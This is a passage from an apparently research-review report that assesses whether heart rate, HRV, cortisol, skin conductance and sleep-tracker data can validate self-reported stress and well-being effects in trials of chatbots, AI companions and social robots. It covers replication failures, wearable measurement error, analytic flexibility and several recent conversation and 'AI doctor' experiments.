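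Some stress also lasts much longer than any of these measurement windows. A worker with a seriously ill parent might report high stress every day for months while their heart rate stays much the same, because nothing in particular happens when they are prompted to rate it.

### The meaning of "stress"

A student who agrees with "I feel stressed right now" probably means that they have too much to do or that something is going wrong, whereas Garmin's stress score is based on heart rate, HRV and movement. This is the "semantic gap" described earlier.

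Siepe and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The same students used the same watches and phones throughout, yet the association was ten times as strong for sleep as for stress. One sleep measure was about quality and the other about duration, but both clearly referred to the previous night. But sleep is also easier to measure than stress, and each night has one rating and one total, so the two are easy to match in time. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the word "stress".

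In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, participants rated their emotions, including pleasant ones, five times a day for 28 days while a Garmin watch recorded continuously. According to the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, the watch's stress score was associated with moderate and strong positive moods but not with highly aroused negative ones. A chatbot that made its users laugh might therefore appear to be stressing them. The psychologist Van der Mee, interviewed by VU Amsterdam about smartwatches, would like manufacturers to replace the word "stress" with a more neutral term.

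In Martinez's study, however, HRV carried a little information about stress in particular, not just excitement. It predicted positive feelings, negative feelings, anxiety and stress, and it still predicted stress after the researchers controlled for the other three.

If the meaning of the word is part of the problem, more precise questions should help, and laboratory results from Ringgold and colleagues suggest that they do. They found no link between cortisol and reported sadness (0.01), but a link of 0.28 between cortisol and reported worry. A chatbot trial that measures cortisol might therefore do better to ask "were you worried about how you came across?" than "how stressed are you?". This would improve the agreement, but only by narrowing the claim that cortisol is used to check.

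### Awareness of one's own body

Perhaps bodily signals and self-reports disagree because people don't notice what their bodies are doing. Someone may have a fast pulse throughout a tense meeting, report feeling fine, and realise only that evening how tense it was. This explanation is popular with people who sell stress monitors, because it implies that the readings are accurate even when the wearer disagrees with them.

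The argument that poor awareness of the body makes people misjudge their stress assumes that they work out how stressed they are from their heartbeat. But a student who is worried about an exam knows about the worry directly, without estimating their pulse. Poor awareness of the body would make people bad at judging whether their heart is beating fast, which is different from judging whether they feel stressed.

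If this explanation is right, people who are good at sensing their own heartbeat should also show closer agreement between their ratings and their readings. Researchers can measure this ability by asking people to count their heartbeats without touching their pulse and comparing the count with an ECG. The students' slopes did vary a lot, as the explanation would require, but they would also vary if some students wore their watches loosely or had hearts that react more strongly. Siepe and colleagues found that age, gender and depressive symptoms made no significant difference to the link between felt stress and the watch's score, but they didn't compare students by how well they sensed their own bodies.

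Some groups show closer agreement. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which heart rate and HRV correlated with how stressed people felt, but only in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD might pay closer attention to their bodies, or their bodies might react more strongly. But neither explanation has much support, because a second study found that PTSD made no difference to the link between heart rate and felt stress.

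### Separate systems

Only some bodily measures of stress agreed with one another in Ringgold and colleagues' data. This is a problem for every explanation so far, because they all treat stress as one state that both bodily measures and the questionnaire reflect. Heart rate and the rise in cortisol correlated at 0.53 to 0.56, more strongly than either did with any part of the questionnaire. But alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that researchers use as a sign of sympathetic activity, did not correlate significantly with either cortisol (0.16) or heart rate (0.04 to 0.18).

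Feelings don't form a single scale either. In the same data, changes in distress and changes in worry correlated at just 0.14.

Ringgold and colleagues raise the possibility that the parts of the stress response are not strongly or consistently coordinated, because each reacts to the demands of a particular situation. For example, running for a bus requires a faster heartbeat but no worry, while waiting for a medical result may involve a lot of worry but little physical demand on the heart. In a more extreme example, Weber and colleagues cite research in which people with PTSD had weaker cortisol responses than usual, while other studies found stronger heart rate or blood pressure responses. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same patients depending on whether they measured cortisol or pulse.

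Two explanations best account for the results from watches, which error and timing clearly can't fully explain. One is that the heart, hormones and feelings are separate systems, and the other is that "stress" has more than one meaning. They are hard to tell apart because, if the systems are separate, using one word for all of them is bound to cause confusion.

### Predicting feelings better than chance

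Many signals together might reveal how someone feels even if the links between single measures are weak. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports a test of this with 245 people who had depression. Their phones and watches collected data while they answered 15 questions about their mood, motivation, interest and pleasure, across 23,812 sessions. The researchers trained machine-learning models on 195 people and tested them on the other 50. The models predicted answers to 11 of the 15 questions better than chance.

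This is evidence that sensor data contain some information about feelings. If the models' predictions were no better than chance, we would expect fewer than one of the 15 questions to pass such a test at the usual 5% level. It is also harder to predict a person's feelings when the model hasn't been trained on that person's earlier answers.

Better than chance can still mean barely better, though. The 50 test participants would have contributed about 4,900 sessions if they answered as often as the rest. With that many, a model that was right 52% of the time on a fifty-fifty question would beat chance comfortably, at least if the sessions were independent. Even the association of 0.026 in Siepe and colleagues' study was significantly above zero. Earlier studies that Martinez reviews show how modest the gains can be:

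| People | Task | Correct | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | High or low stress | 56% | 50% |
| 35 | Low, moderate or high stress | 59% | 40% |
| 8 | High or low stress | 78% | 59% |

The best result comes from the smallest study, and the models for people with depression also used information about behaviour, which isn't a bodily signal. Someone who stays at home all day and barely moves may well be in a low mood, and a phone could detect that without heart data. That would be useful for noticing when a patient needs help, but it lends little support to using heart rate or HRV to check what people say.

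### Which measure is wrong?

Correlation is symmetrical, so a low correlation between bodily signals and what people say can't show which measure, if either, is inaccurate. Finding out requires evidence beyond those two measures.

Suppose a woman says she feels calm after talking to a chatbot, but her watch gives her a stress score of 85. If an ECG shows that her heart was beating normally, the watch misread her pulse. If the ECG confirms a fast pulse, she may still feel calm. To show that her report was wrong, researchers would need evidence about the feeling itself, such as a different answer when she knows the chatbot's makers won't see it.

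The low correlations show that one measure can't substitute for the other. If a company tells a user that a score of 85 means they feel stressed, the results of Siepe and colleagues are evidence against that claim, but not against the more modest claim that the score reflects heart activity. Siepe and colleagues also point out that a signal unrelated to how people feel now might still help predict something else about them. In Leiden University's account of the study, co-author Eiko Fried doubts that "objective" is the right label for wearable data, but recommends combining the data with people's own reports.

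Users who report feeling better may be telling the truth even if their watch readings stay flat. Suppose a chatbot lowers stress by a full point on the seven-point scale, which is a large effect. If the watch's score follows felt stress as loosely as it did among the students, it will fall by about 0.49 points. Even after months of averaging, the standard deviation between students' typical scores was 6.6 points, so the effect on the watch's score would be d = 0.49 / 6.6, or about 0.07. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to detect it. A trial with 100 people in each group would therefore probably find no change in the watch's score even if every user's report were accurate. It would probably also find no change if the users were only being polite, so researchers couldn't use the watch to distinguish between the two cases.

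## How well the findings replicate and how accurate wearables are

Bodily measures follow people's feelings only loosely, but they could still be useful for what they measure directly, such as stress hormones or hours of sleep. For that, findings have to replicate and devices have to be accurate. But some famous hormone findings have failed to replicate, and watches measure average heart rate much better than heart rate variability (HRV) or sleep stages.

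### Power posing

Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported in *Power Posing* that two minutes in a powerful-looking posture can change a person's hormones. They randomly assigned 42 people to hold either expansive poses, such as sitting with their feet up on a desk, or closed poses with their limbs held in. An experimenter arranged each person's arms and legs, pretending to test where heart electrodes should go. Participants gave saliva samples before posing and about 17 minutes afterwards. They also rated how powerful they felt and chose whether to risk $2 on a fair bet.

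Cuddy's TED talk on the subject drew tens of millions of views, according to Fortune (2016). In 2015 another team repeated the experiment with 200 people, who held each pose for three minutes instead of one. This time participants read their instructions on a computer, so the experimenter didn't know which poses they were holding.

| Outcome | Original study (42 people) | Replication (200 people) |
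|---|---|---|
| Felt power, from 1 to 4 | 0.74 points higher after expansive poses | 0.25 points higher after expansive poses |
| Cortisol | Fell after expansive poses, rose after closed ones | No significant difference |
| Testosterone | Rose after expansive poses, fell after closed ones | No significant difference |
| Risky bets | 86% took the bet after expansive poses, 60% after closed ones | No significant difference |

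The replication had a more than 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. A later study that followed the original procedure more closely also found no significant effects, according to *Repeatedly adopting power postures does not affect hormonal correlates of dominance*.

In 2016 Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effect. Her statement, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, explains how the original results came about. The team tested people in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5 and checked the betting result along the way, which made it more likely that they would find a significant difference by chance. They asked many questions about power and reported the ones that "worked". The experimenters knew the hypothesis. Winning a bet can raise testosterone, and participants learned at once whether they had won. Those who had held expansive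 poses bet more often, so they had more chances to win.

Few of these faults apply to the cortisol result. Carney says that the effect was significant whether or not the team left out extreme readings. Participants could hardly have faked a change in cortisol, but the effect still failed to replicate. The effect on felt power did replicate, even though the team had picked its questions selectively. According to a summary of later research published by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, such poses affect subjective experience but not physiology.

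Advocates of bodily measures could argue instead that the poses did nothing, that cortisol correctly showed no effect, and that participants may have said they felt powerful because the purpose of a chest-out pose is easy to guess. The replication can't rule this out, because a bias that affects every study will replicate too. But this argument relies on the cortisol result from the replication's 200 participants, and people who relied on the 2010 cortisol result would have been misled until the replication five years later.

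### Oxytocin and trust

In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that influences social behaviour, made people more trusting. By 2015 six studies had failed to replicate this, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. Fehr and others then ran a much larger test, described in *Oxytocin and Trust*, in which they gave 677 men either oxytocin or a saline spray. They concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

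The data contained a hint that oxytocin might work in men who are not very trusting. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports a 2026 study that tested this in 359 such men. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those who received a placebo. However, Kroll and colleagues pooled data from 532 people and found that oxytocin had either no effect or one too small for most laboratories to study, whatever people's initial level of trust. The Zurich study is the better test of the narrower claim, because the researchers stated that claim in advance and recruited only men it applied to. Even so, narrowing the claim from people in general to distrustful men took about 20 years.

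### When a stress test doesn't raise cortisol

Even the Trier Social Stress Test, a much stronger treatment than holding a pose, doesn't always raise cortisol. In *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 80 socially anxious students did either a virtual-reality version of the test or a harmless speech and easy sums. The stressed group reported more stress immediately afterwards, but cortisol fell steadily in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

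Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why the students' stress ratings rose but their cortisol did not. Seventy of the 80 students were women, whose cortisol tends to rise less than men's, and social anxiety may alter the hormonal response. Virtual judges may also be less threatening than real ones. Several other studies using the same virtual-reality program also found higher stress ratings without higher cortisol. Chatbots are also artificial conversation partners, so they too might upset people without raising their cortisol.

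Brain recordings made after the stress test differed between the groups. This suggests that the test had a real effect, and that the students weren't reporting stress only because they could tell it was expected. The evidence is only modest because the researchers made many comparisons.

Celestin, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy*, reviewed 33 studies with 2,418 participants.

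Nine of the 19 studies that used a social stressor found a significant cortisol response, as did eight of the 16 that used the Trier test. Two of those 16 didn't report whether cortisol rose. Five of the six that found no significant response had seated the participants or used two female judges instead of a man and a woman.

Pregnancy can raise cortisol to seven times its usual level and often dampens the response to stress, so these results may not apply to other people. The point about posture probably does apply to them. Celestin and colleagues cite evidence that cortisol rises less when people sit than when they stand, and chatbot users normally sit.

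Sample size matters too. In the meta-analysis by Gu and colleagues, all nine job-interview studies that found no significant rise in cortisol had fewer than 40 participants. They recommend testing at least 40, based on an effect of 0.82 standard deviations. The same calculation gives a little over 80 with their lower estimate of 0.55, which allows for missing studies.

### Small samples and large differences between people

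Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* (Quintana, 2020) reports an average power of 12.2% across 107 oxytocin studies. Studies with such low power miss most real effects, and their significant results are less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. With 12.2% power, they detect about 12 of the true ones. At the usual 5% significance level, about 45 of the 900 false ones also look significant, so only 12 of the 57 positive findings (21%) are correct. With 80% power, 80 of 125 (64%) would be correct.

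Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. In a simple comparison with 21 people in each group, as in the original power-posing study, a difference has to be at least about 0.62 standard deviations to count as significant. The cortisol difference works out at roughly 0.95 standard deviations in the original study and was about 0.16 in the replication. If 0.16 is the true size, a study of 42 people could report a significant effect only by overstating it at least about fourfold.

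People's cortisol levels differ so much that small effects are hard to detect. In the first saliva samples from the power-posing study, cortisol averaged 0.16 micrograms per decilitre with a standard deviation of 0.19, though a few extreme readings probably account for some of that spread. With this much variation, two groups of 21 could easily differ by 0.06 before anyone posed, while the average across all participants fell by only 0.04 during the experiment.

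Researchers therefore look at how much each person changes. This removes stable differences between people, but it combines the random error of two readings. If both readings have the same spread and correlate at r, then:

spread of the changes = spread of single readings × √(2 × (1 − r))

If people's first and final readings have a correlation of 0.8, the changes between them have 63% of the spread of the original readings, so real effects are easier to detect. If the correlation is 0.3, the changes have 118% of that spread, and the researchers would have done better to compare the final readings alone. Using changes helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, which is more likely for a resting measure than for one that swings from hour to hour.

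### Many ways to analyse the same heartbeats

Before calculating HRV, researchers have to decide which heartbeats look like errors, how to replace them, and whether to remove slow trends. *(A plan to reveal) Extreme undisclosed analytical flexibility in HRV* (Heathers and Holcombe, 2014) lists choices that the two researchers could justify from published work. Four ways to identify errors, four ways to correct them, four sampling rates, a yes-or-no choice about the start of the recording, and 85 HRV measures give 10,880 combinations. Including the various ways of removing trends brings the total to more than 400,000.

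Heathers and Holcombe planned to have software search these 400,000 combinations for "significant" differences where none existed, such as between the first and second five minutes of the same person's rest. They reported no results from this search, so 400,000 is the number of possible analyses, not of false findings, and many of those analyses would give almost the same answer. They also defend heart rate variability (HRV), at its best, as a measure with clear biological foundations. They want researchers to fix the analysis in advance and publish the intervals between heartbeats, which take up very little storage.

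A comparison of four wearable devices suggests that sensible ways of cleaning the data may lead to the same direction of effect but different strengths. *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* analysed RMSSD, an HRV measure based on differences between successive beats, after three kinds of data cleaning. The device and the task explained about 20% of the variation with minimal cleaning, and 44% after the researchers removed movement errors and implausible changes in heart rate. The direction of the effects stayed the same. Comparing three reasonable methods is a much milder test than searching through 400,000, but the result does show that careful cleaning can reveal an effect as well as create a false one.

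The choice of HRV measure is another source of false findings. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Temporal Dynamics of Heart-Rate Variability During a Prolonged 2-Back Task*, had students do a memory task for an hour at the time they usually napped. Mental fatigue ratings rose from 19 to 47 out of 100, and reactions slowed by 36 milliseconds. Using data from 22 students, the researchers tested whether changes in 19 HRV measures differed between stages of the task. Several differences were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but none were after a correction for the number of tests.

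A team that reported only RMSSD could have claimed an effect. RMSSD was one of the four measures that came closest to remaining significant after the correction. All four are based on differences between successive heartbeats, so they are nearly the same result counted four times. With only 22 students, the study also can't show that fatigue leaves HRV unchanged.

Selective reporting is hard to spot because readers see only the analysis that researchers chose to publish. *Computational analysis of heart rate variability in ASD and ADHD*, a review of studies of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found that the studies varied substantially in how they processed their data and how they reported the processing steps.

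Researchers can also score cortisol in different ways, by the rise from baseline, the total over the session or the trend over time. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* notes that these measures often give inconsistent results within one study. If one person's cortisol rises from 4 to 8 units while another's stays at 10, the first has the larger rise and the second has the larger total, so either could count as more stressed.

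### What the LF/HF ratio measures

Researchers can also split HRV into a low-frequency band (LF), from 0.04 to 0.15 cycles a second, and a high-frequency band (HF), from 0.15 to 0.40. On a popular interpretation, LF reflects sympathetic activity and HF reflects parasympathetic activity. The ratio of LF to HF would then show the "balance" between them, and a high ratio would mean stress.

Meng and colleagues warn against treating the LF/HF ratio as a direct measure of that balance. The ratio also depends on how fast a person breathes. The heart's breathing rhythm falls in the HF band at 15 breaths a minute (0.25 cycles a second) but in the LF band at six (0.10 cycles a second), even though it still comes mostly from parasympathetic nerves at the slower rate.

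In a made-up example, breathing contributes 600 units of variation, and other sources contribute 300 units to LF and 100 to HF. At 15 breaths a minute, the breathing variation falls in HF, so the LF/HF ratio is 300 / 700, or 0.43. At six breaths a minute, it falls in LF, and the ratio is 900 / 100, or 9. If a chatbot guided a user through a slow-breathing exercise that produced this change, the ratio would rise 21-fold, and anyone using it to measure stress would wrongly conclude that the exercise had made the user much more stressed.

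RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, can also be hard to interpret when breathing changes. In *Feasibility, safety, and preliminary outcomes of a school-based intervention*, adolescents breathed at six breaths a minute while a device stimulated a branch of the vagus nerve through the ear. In the nine whose data the researchers analysed, RMSSD was lower than at rest, although slow breathing is often expected to raise it. The researchers don't attribute this to an effect on the vagus nerve, because the breathing pattern had also changed.

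If a chatbot calms people and they breathe more slowly as a result, statistically correcting for breathing can remove a real benefit from the results. Quigley and colleagues consider a result easiest to interpret when it appears both with and without the correction.

### Polyvagal theory

Some therapists and wellness companies treat heart rate variability (HRV) as a sign that a person feels safe with others. They often draw on polyvagal theory, which the psychologist Stephen Porges proposed in the 1990s. According to the theory, the vagus nerve of mammals has two pathways to the heart. The newer one works with the muscles of the face and voice and supports calm social contact, while the older one can shut the body down under extreme threat. Porges uses how much heart rate rises and falls with breathing as an index of the newer pathway. On this view, a rise in HRV during a conversation with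 an AI companion could mean that the user felt safe and connected.

Critics, including the psychophysiologist Paul Grossman, argue that the supposedly older pathway has little influence on heart rate in mammals, and that heart rate also varies with breathing in other vertebrates. They also dispute the measurement, because the size of this variation can change with the rate and depth of breathing even when vagal activity stays the same.

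Porges replies that the critics misrepresent the theory. He argues that it concerns how mammals came to coordinate these pathways with social behaviour, and that it doesn't require the breathing rhythm to be unique to mammals. This may answer the evolutionary objection, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem.

### Heart rate and HRV from the wrist

An ECG records a sharp electrical spike at each heartbeat. Most watches instead shine light into the skin and measure how much is reflected as blood pulses through. The pulse wave has a rounder peak than the ECG spike, and its travel time from heart to wrist varies slightly, so a watch times each beat less precisely.

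This hardly affects average heart rate. Over five minutes, the average depends on the number of beats and the times of the first and last, and an error of 20 milliseconds in 300,000 makes no practical difference. RMSSD is much more sensitive because each successive difference depends on the timing of three beats:

(t₃ − t₂) − (t₂ − t₁) = t₃ − 2t₂ + t₁

If the watch misplaces each beat by a random error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the error in this difference is σ² + 4σ² + σ², or 6σ². So:

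measured RMSSD ≈ √(true RMSSD² + 6σ²)

| True RMSSD | Measured, with σ = 5 ms | Measured, with σ = 10 ms | Measured, with σ = 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 23 | 32 | 53 |
| 40 ms | 42 | 47 | 63 |
| 80 ms | 81 | 84 | 94 |

Random timing errors therefore make people look more relaxed than they are, and the distortion is largest for people with low HRV. In the earlier example, one group types to a chatbot while another listens to music. If both groups have a true RMSSD of 40 milliseconds, but typing raises the timing error from 10 to 20 milliseconds, the chatbot group's recorded RMSSD will be 63 and the music group's will be 47.

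A device that measures heart rate accurately may not measure heart rate variability (HRV) accurately. Meng and colleagues recorded heartbeats with a sensor in a seat cushion. In an earlier test, the sensor's heart rate readings had a typical error of 0.77 beats a minute against an ECG, and a correlation of 0.9986. But they acknowledge that they did not fully check its HRV figures during the memory task.

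Movement also causes larger errors. The watch shifts on the skin, and during walking or running its software can report the rhythm of the arm as the pulse. Conditions are best during sleep, because the wearer lies still for hours and the software can discard bad stretches of data. A trial that needs HRV during the conversation should use an ECG or a chest strap.

### How trackers distort changes in sleep

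Sleep trackers usually recognise sleep better than wakefulness, because a person lying awake without moving looks much like a sleeper. To use invented figures, a tracker might label 95% of sleep correctly but mistake half of the time awake for sleep.

| Eight hours in bed | Actual sleep | Recorded sleep | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sleeper | 7 h | 7 h 9 min | 9 min too long |
| Poor sleeper | 5 h | 6 h 15 min | 75 min too long |
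| Same poor sleeper after improving | 6 h | 6 h 42 min | 42 min too long |

The poor sleeper gained an hour of sleep, but the tracker recorded a gain of only 27 minutes. The tracker counts 95% of sleeping minutes as sleep, but it also counts 50% of waking minutes, so each waking minute that becomes sleep adds only 0.45 minutes to the record on average. If an app improved sleep by 18 minutes a night, the effect that the model trial of a companion app was designed to detect, the tracker would show a gain of about eight. The trial might still detect the effect, because differences between people would shrink by the same proportion, but the company and its users would underestimate it.

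Sleep stages are harder to measure, and a plausible total for one stage can hide many errors. Suppose someone sleeps for 420 minutes, 63 of them in deep sleep. A tracker that correctly labels 60% of deep sleep and mislabels 10% of other sleep as deep will report about 74 minutes of deep sleep. That total is only 11 minutes too high, but almost half of the reported minutes were not deep sleep.

### Updates, gaps and differences between wearers

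When companies change the formulas behind their scores, as Google and WHOOP have done, studies without a comparison group are affected most. In a randomised trial where everyone wears the same model and receives the update on the same day, the change adds noise but shouldn't favour either group. Researchers can avoid the problem by storing the intervals between heartbeats, but not every company lets them export this data.

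Missing data can be as damaging as inaccurate data. Li and colleagues had usable skin conductance responses from 58 of their 80 participants in one task and only 43 in another. Meng and colleagues excluded four of 26 people from the HRV analysis, mostly for standing up or moving too much. People excluded for moving may also be the most uncomfortable.

At home, people may forget to wear the ring on their worst nights. Suppose someone sleeps for seven hours on 20 nights and five hours on ten. The true average is 6 hours 20 minutes. If they forget the ring on half of the short nights, the measured average is 6 hours 36 minutes. That 16-minute error is nearly as large as the model trial's target. It would bias the comparison if, for example, only the companion group stayed up late talking and left the ring on its charger.

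Accuracy can also depend on the wearer. Melanin absorbs some of the green light that many watches use, so the signal can be weaker on darker skin. Devices can compensate with brighter light, but studies disagree about how much error remains. Poor circulation also weakens the signal. An irregular heartbeat can inflate RMSSD, and a pacemaker may set the heart's rhythm. These conditions are more common in old age, so a watch validated on healthy students may work less well for the isolated older people who might gain most from an AI companion.

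### Ranking the measures

The order below is a judgement of how well each measure replicates and how accurately researchers can record it in a chatbot trial. It doesn't rank the measures by how much they reveal about well-being.

| Rank | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average heart rate at rest | Timing errors largely cancel out, and most watches can measure it |
| 2 | Total sleep over many nights | Trackers understate changes, but in a fairly predictable way |
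| 3 | Salivary cortisol | Rises reliably on average before a live, hostile panel, but often not under milder or virtual stress |
| 4 | Skin conductance | Responds to many kinds of arousal, but researchers can lose a large share of recordings |
| 5 | RMSSD from the wrist | Sensitive to movement, breathing and data cleaning |
| 6 | Sleep stages from a watch or ring | Totals can look right when many of the labels are wrong |
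| 7 | LF/HF ratio and commercial stress scores | The usual reading of the ratio is unsound, and companies can change their formulas |

RMSSD would move up to third place if researchers recorded it with an ECG while people sat still, measured their breathing, and chose the analysis beforehand. Cortisol would drop to the bottom half in a trial of ordinary, friendly conversations, which may not cause a hormonal response.

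## What trials of chatbots, companions and robots have found in the body

Few chatbot trials have taken any of these measurements. Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*, reviewed 34 controlled studies from 2015 to 2025. All of them measured stress, and in about half, reported stress fell significantly more among chatbot users than among controls. None used heart rate variability (HRV) as a main outcome. The reviewers write in their abstract that few studies included bodily measures, but in their introduction that none did. "Few" is probably right. Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*, for example, ran a randomised trial of an animated character and listed physiology among their keywords.

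Researchers have published more bodily data since then, most of it in 2026. Nearly all of it covers minutes or hours, not weeks.

### Human and chatbot conversations both lowered HRV

Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, randomly assigned 297 people to a conversation with a person, a conversation with a chatbot, or a control condition. Talking with a person reduced loneliness and increased connection more than talking with a chatbot did, which matches the UBC result for loneliness. HRV fell in both kinds of conversation.

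Proctor and colleagues explain the fall with an idea they call "social activation energy", after the energy a chemical reaction needs to start. They suggest that talking to someone puts a short-term demand on the body, and that a human partner makes up for this with a larger psychological reward.

HRV would have been a misleading ground truth in this trial. High HRV is usually taken to mean relaxation, and on that reading both conversations harmed people. HRV also gave no sign that the human conversation had done more good than the chatbot conversation. A difference in HRV between the two can't be ruled out, because the study is public only as a conference abstract, without effect sizes. If the three groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.4 or more.

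Talking is a simpler explanation for the fall. Someone at rest might take 15 breaths a minute. A person who is speaking breathes in quickly and then lets the air out slowly over a sentence, so the rate may drop to eight or so. Suppose that the interval between heartbeats rises and falls in a smooth wave with each breath, by A milliseconds either side of its average. If the person takes f breaths a second and the average interval is T seconds, then:

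RMSSD = √2 × A × sin(π × f × T)

With A at 40 milliseconds and T at 0.8 seconds, RMSSD is about 33 milliseconds at 15 breaths a minute and about 19 milliseconds at eight. The swing in the heartbeat is the same size in both cases, but slower breathing spreads it over more beats, so neighbouring intervals differ less.

In practice, slower breathing usually enlarges the swing, which counteracts the fall. In this example the swing would have to grow by almost 80% to cancel it. Speech is also less regular than a smooth wave, so nobody can predict the net effect for a given conversation without measuring breathing.

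The high-frequency part of HRV is even more vulnerable to this problem. At eight breaths a minute, the breathing rhythm is already below the high-frequency band, so the measure falls sharply even if the speaker is at ease.

The abstract doesn't specify whether participants spoke or typed, or what the control group did. If participants typed, breathing would explain less of the drop in HRV, but composing replies takes mental effort, which can also lower HRV. Sensor error is an unlikely cause, because timing errors from a moving wrist raise RMSSD, a measure of HRV.

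Further experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If talking lowers HRV | If connecting with someone lowers HRV |
|---|---|---|
| Have a control group read aloud, alone, for as long as the others talk | HRV falls about as much as in conversation | HRV falls less than in conversation |
| Hold the conversations by text, and have controls copy out text | HRV is about the same in both groups | HRV is lower in conversation |
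| Compare the minutes when people listen with the minutes when they speak | HRV recovers while they listen | HRV stays low while they listen |
| Compare people within the human-conversation group | The biggest talkers show the biggest falls | Those who come to feel most connected show the biggest falls |

*Exploring Heart Rate Variability and Heart Rate Dynamics Using Wearables* (2025) used a design that would also help trials of chatbots. Groups of three people wore sensors while each gave a two-and-a-half-minute speech to the others. Participants spent 45 seconds silently thinking about the speech beforehand and 45 seconds silently reflecting on it afterwards. Speaking can't explain a fall in HRV during the silent anticipation. Forty-five seconds is a short recording, though, and a chatbot trial could easily allow five minutes.

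Until someone runs such tests, talking is the better explanation. It predicts that HRV would fall whether the partner was human or not, as Proctor and colleagues found. Their own explanation requires that talking to the chatbot strained the body but gave people less in return. That is possible, since people may put effort into a conversation that turns out to be disappointing. But it would need evidence that people who experienced more strain also got more reward.

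### The same change, read in opposite ways

Proctor and colleagues interpret lower variability as a drawback of conversation, while Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, interpret it as a sign of calm.

The study had 35 participants aged 70 or over, with an average age of 78. Each person answered questions from a human and from Navel, a robot 72 centimetres tall with large animated eyes, in random order. Navel followed a script, and an experimenter in another room chose its replies. A radar sensor measured heart rate from tiny movements of the chest, so participants didn't have to wear a sensor.

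Heart rate did not differ significantly between the two partners. In one of the four groups, for example, it averaged 76.2 beats a minute with the robot and 79.0 with the human. The standard deviation of heart rate was also smaller with the robot in three of the four groups. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude from these trends that people were more relaxed with the robot.

The evidence is too weak to show either that robots are calming or that robots and humans have the same effect on the heart. The researchers' rule was to discuss any p-value between 0.05 and 0.20 as a "marginal trend" where appropriate, but 15% of tests will land in that range when there is no effect. Everyone met both partners, but the statistical tests compared the people who were with the robot at a given stage with the people who were with the human. With 16 people in one group and 19 in the other, the tests could reliably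 detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation or more. Comparing each person's responses to the robot and to the human would have been much more sensitive.

Unlike RMSSD, the standard deviation of heart rate also picks up slow drifts, such as a pulse that settles over ten minutes. A radar sensor may also be less accurate when the chest moves with speech. These differences could explain why the two teams interpreted lower variability differently, but neither had independent evidence for its interpretation. If a fall in variability can count as strain in one study and relaxation in another, researchers can describe almost any result as the one they hoped for.

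Robbemond, Noordzij and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions*, found a similar problem in virtual reality. They reviewed 69 studies of programs meant to reduce stress, with 3,186 participants in total, and rated 62 as weak. They point out that a racing heart is a bad sign in a relaxation program, but some anxiety and arousal are common in effective phobia treatment, where patients deliberately face what they fear. They don't think HRV can be read as a single scale from "relaxed" to "stressed".

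Skin conductance has the same ambiguity in *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), which compared an empathetic animated character with a neutral one. Almost every measure of HRV differed between the two. Sweat responses were larger and rose faster with the empathetic character, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger emotional arousal. But some participants mentioned afterwards that it had made them nervous, which the researchers could not have learned from the sensors. They acknowledge that this nervousness might have contributed to the result. They also suggest that holding a conversation may have masked any subtle difference in brain activity.

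### Bad news from a supposed AI doctor

A larger experiment measured cortisol, which isn't sensitive to breathing in the way that HRV is. Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, had 163 healthy people take part in a role play about Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disease. In the first interview, participants heard that they had a one-in-three chance of having the disease. In the second, after a short break, they heard that they had tested positive. They all knew that no real test had taken place.

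The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the news from a doctor in the room, a doctor on a video call, a text chatbot or a talking avatar. They introduced the chatbot and the avatar as an autonomous AI physician, but a team member secretly operated both, mostly by choosing lines from a script (a "Wizard of Oz" design). The content was the same in all four groups.

| Consultation | Reported stress (0–100) | How credible it felt (0–100) | Multiple-choice questions correct | Visual memory score |
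|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 63.3 | 47.9 | 93% | 75% |
| Doctor on video | 63.7 | 45.3 | 96% | 92% |
| "AI" chatbot | 51.1 | 45.0 | 86% | 64% |
| "AI" avatar | 53.0 | 31.9 | 94% | 85% |

Mayer and colleagues had predicted that the supposed AI would be more stressful than a human doctor, but reported stress averaged 63.5 with the doctor and 52.1 with the "AI", a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. No two of the four groups differed significantly, so the result depends on combining them into pairs.

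The researchers also took five saliva samples from each person, from before the first interview until just before they left. Cortisol fell in every group, probably because nerves about what was coming had raised it at the start. It fell faster in the two "AI" groups combined than with a doctor. If the statistical model counts time in saliva samples and uses natural logarithms, cortisol dropped by about 11.5% from one sample to the next with the "AI" and 7.9% with a doctor, or by about 39% and 28% over the whole visit.

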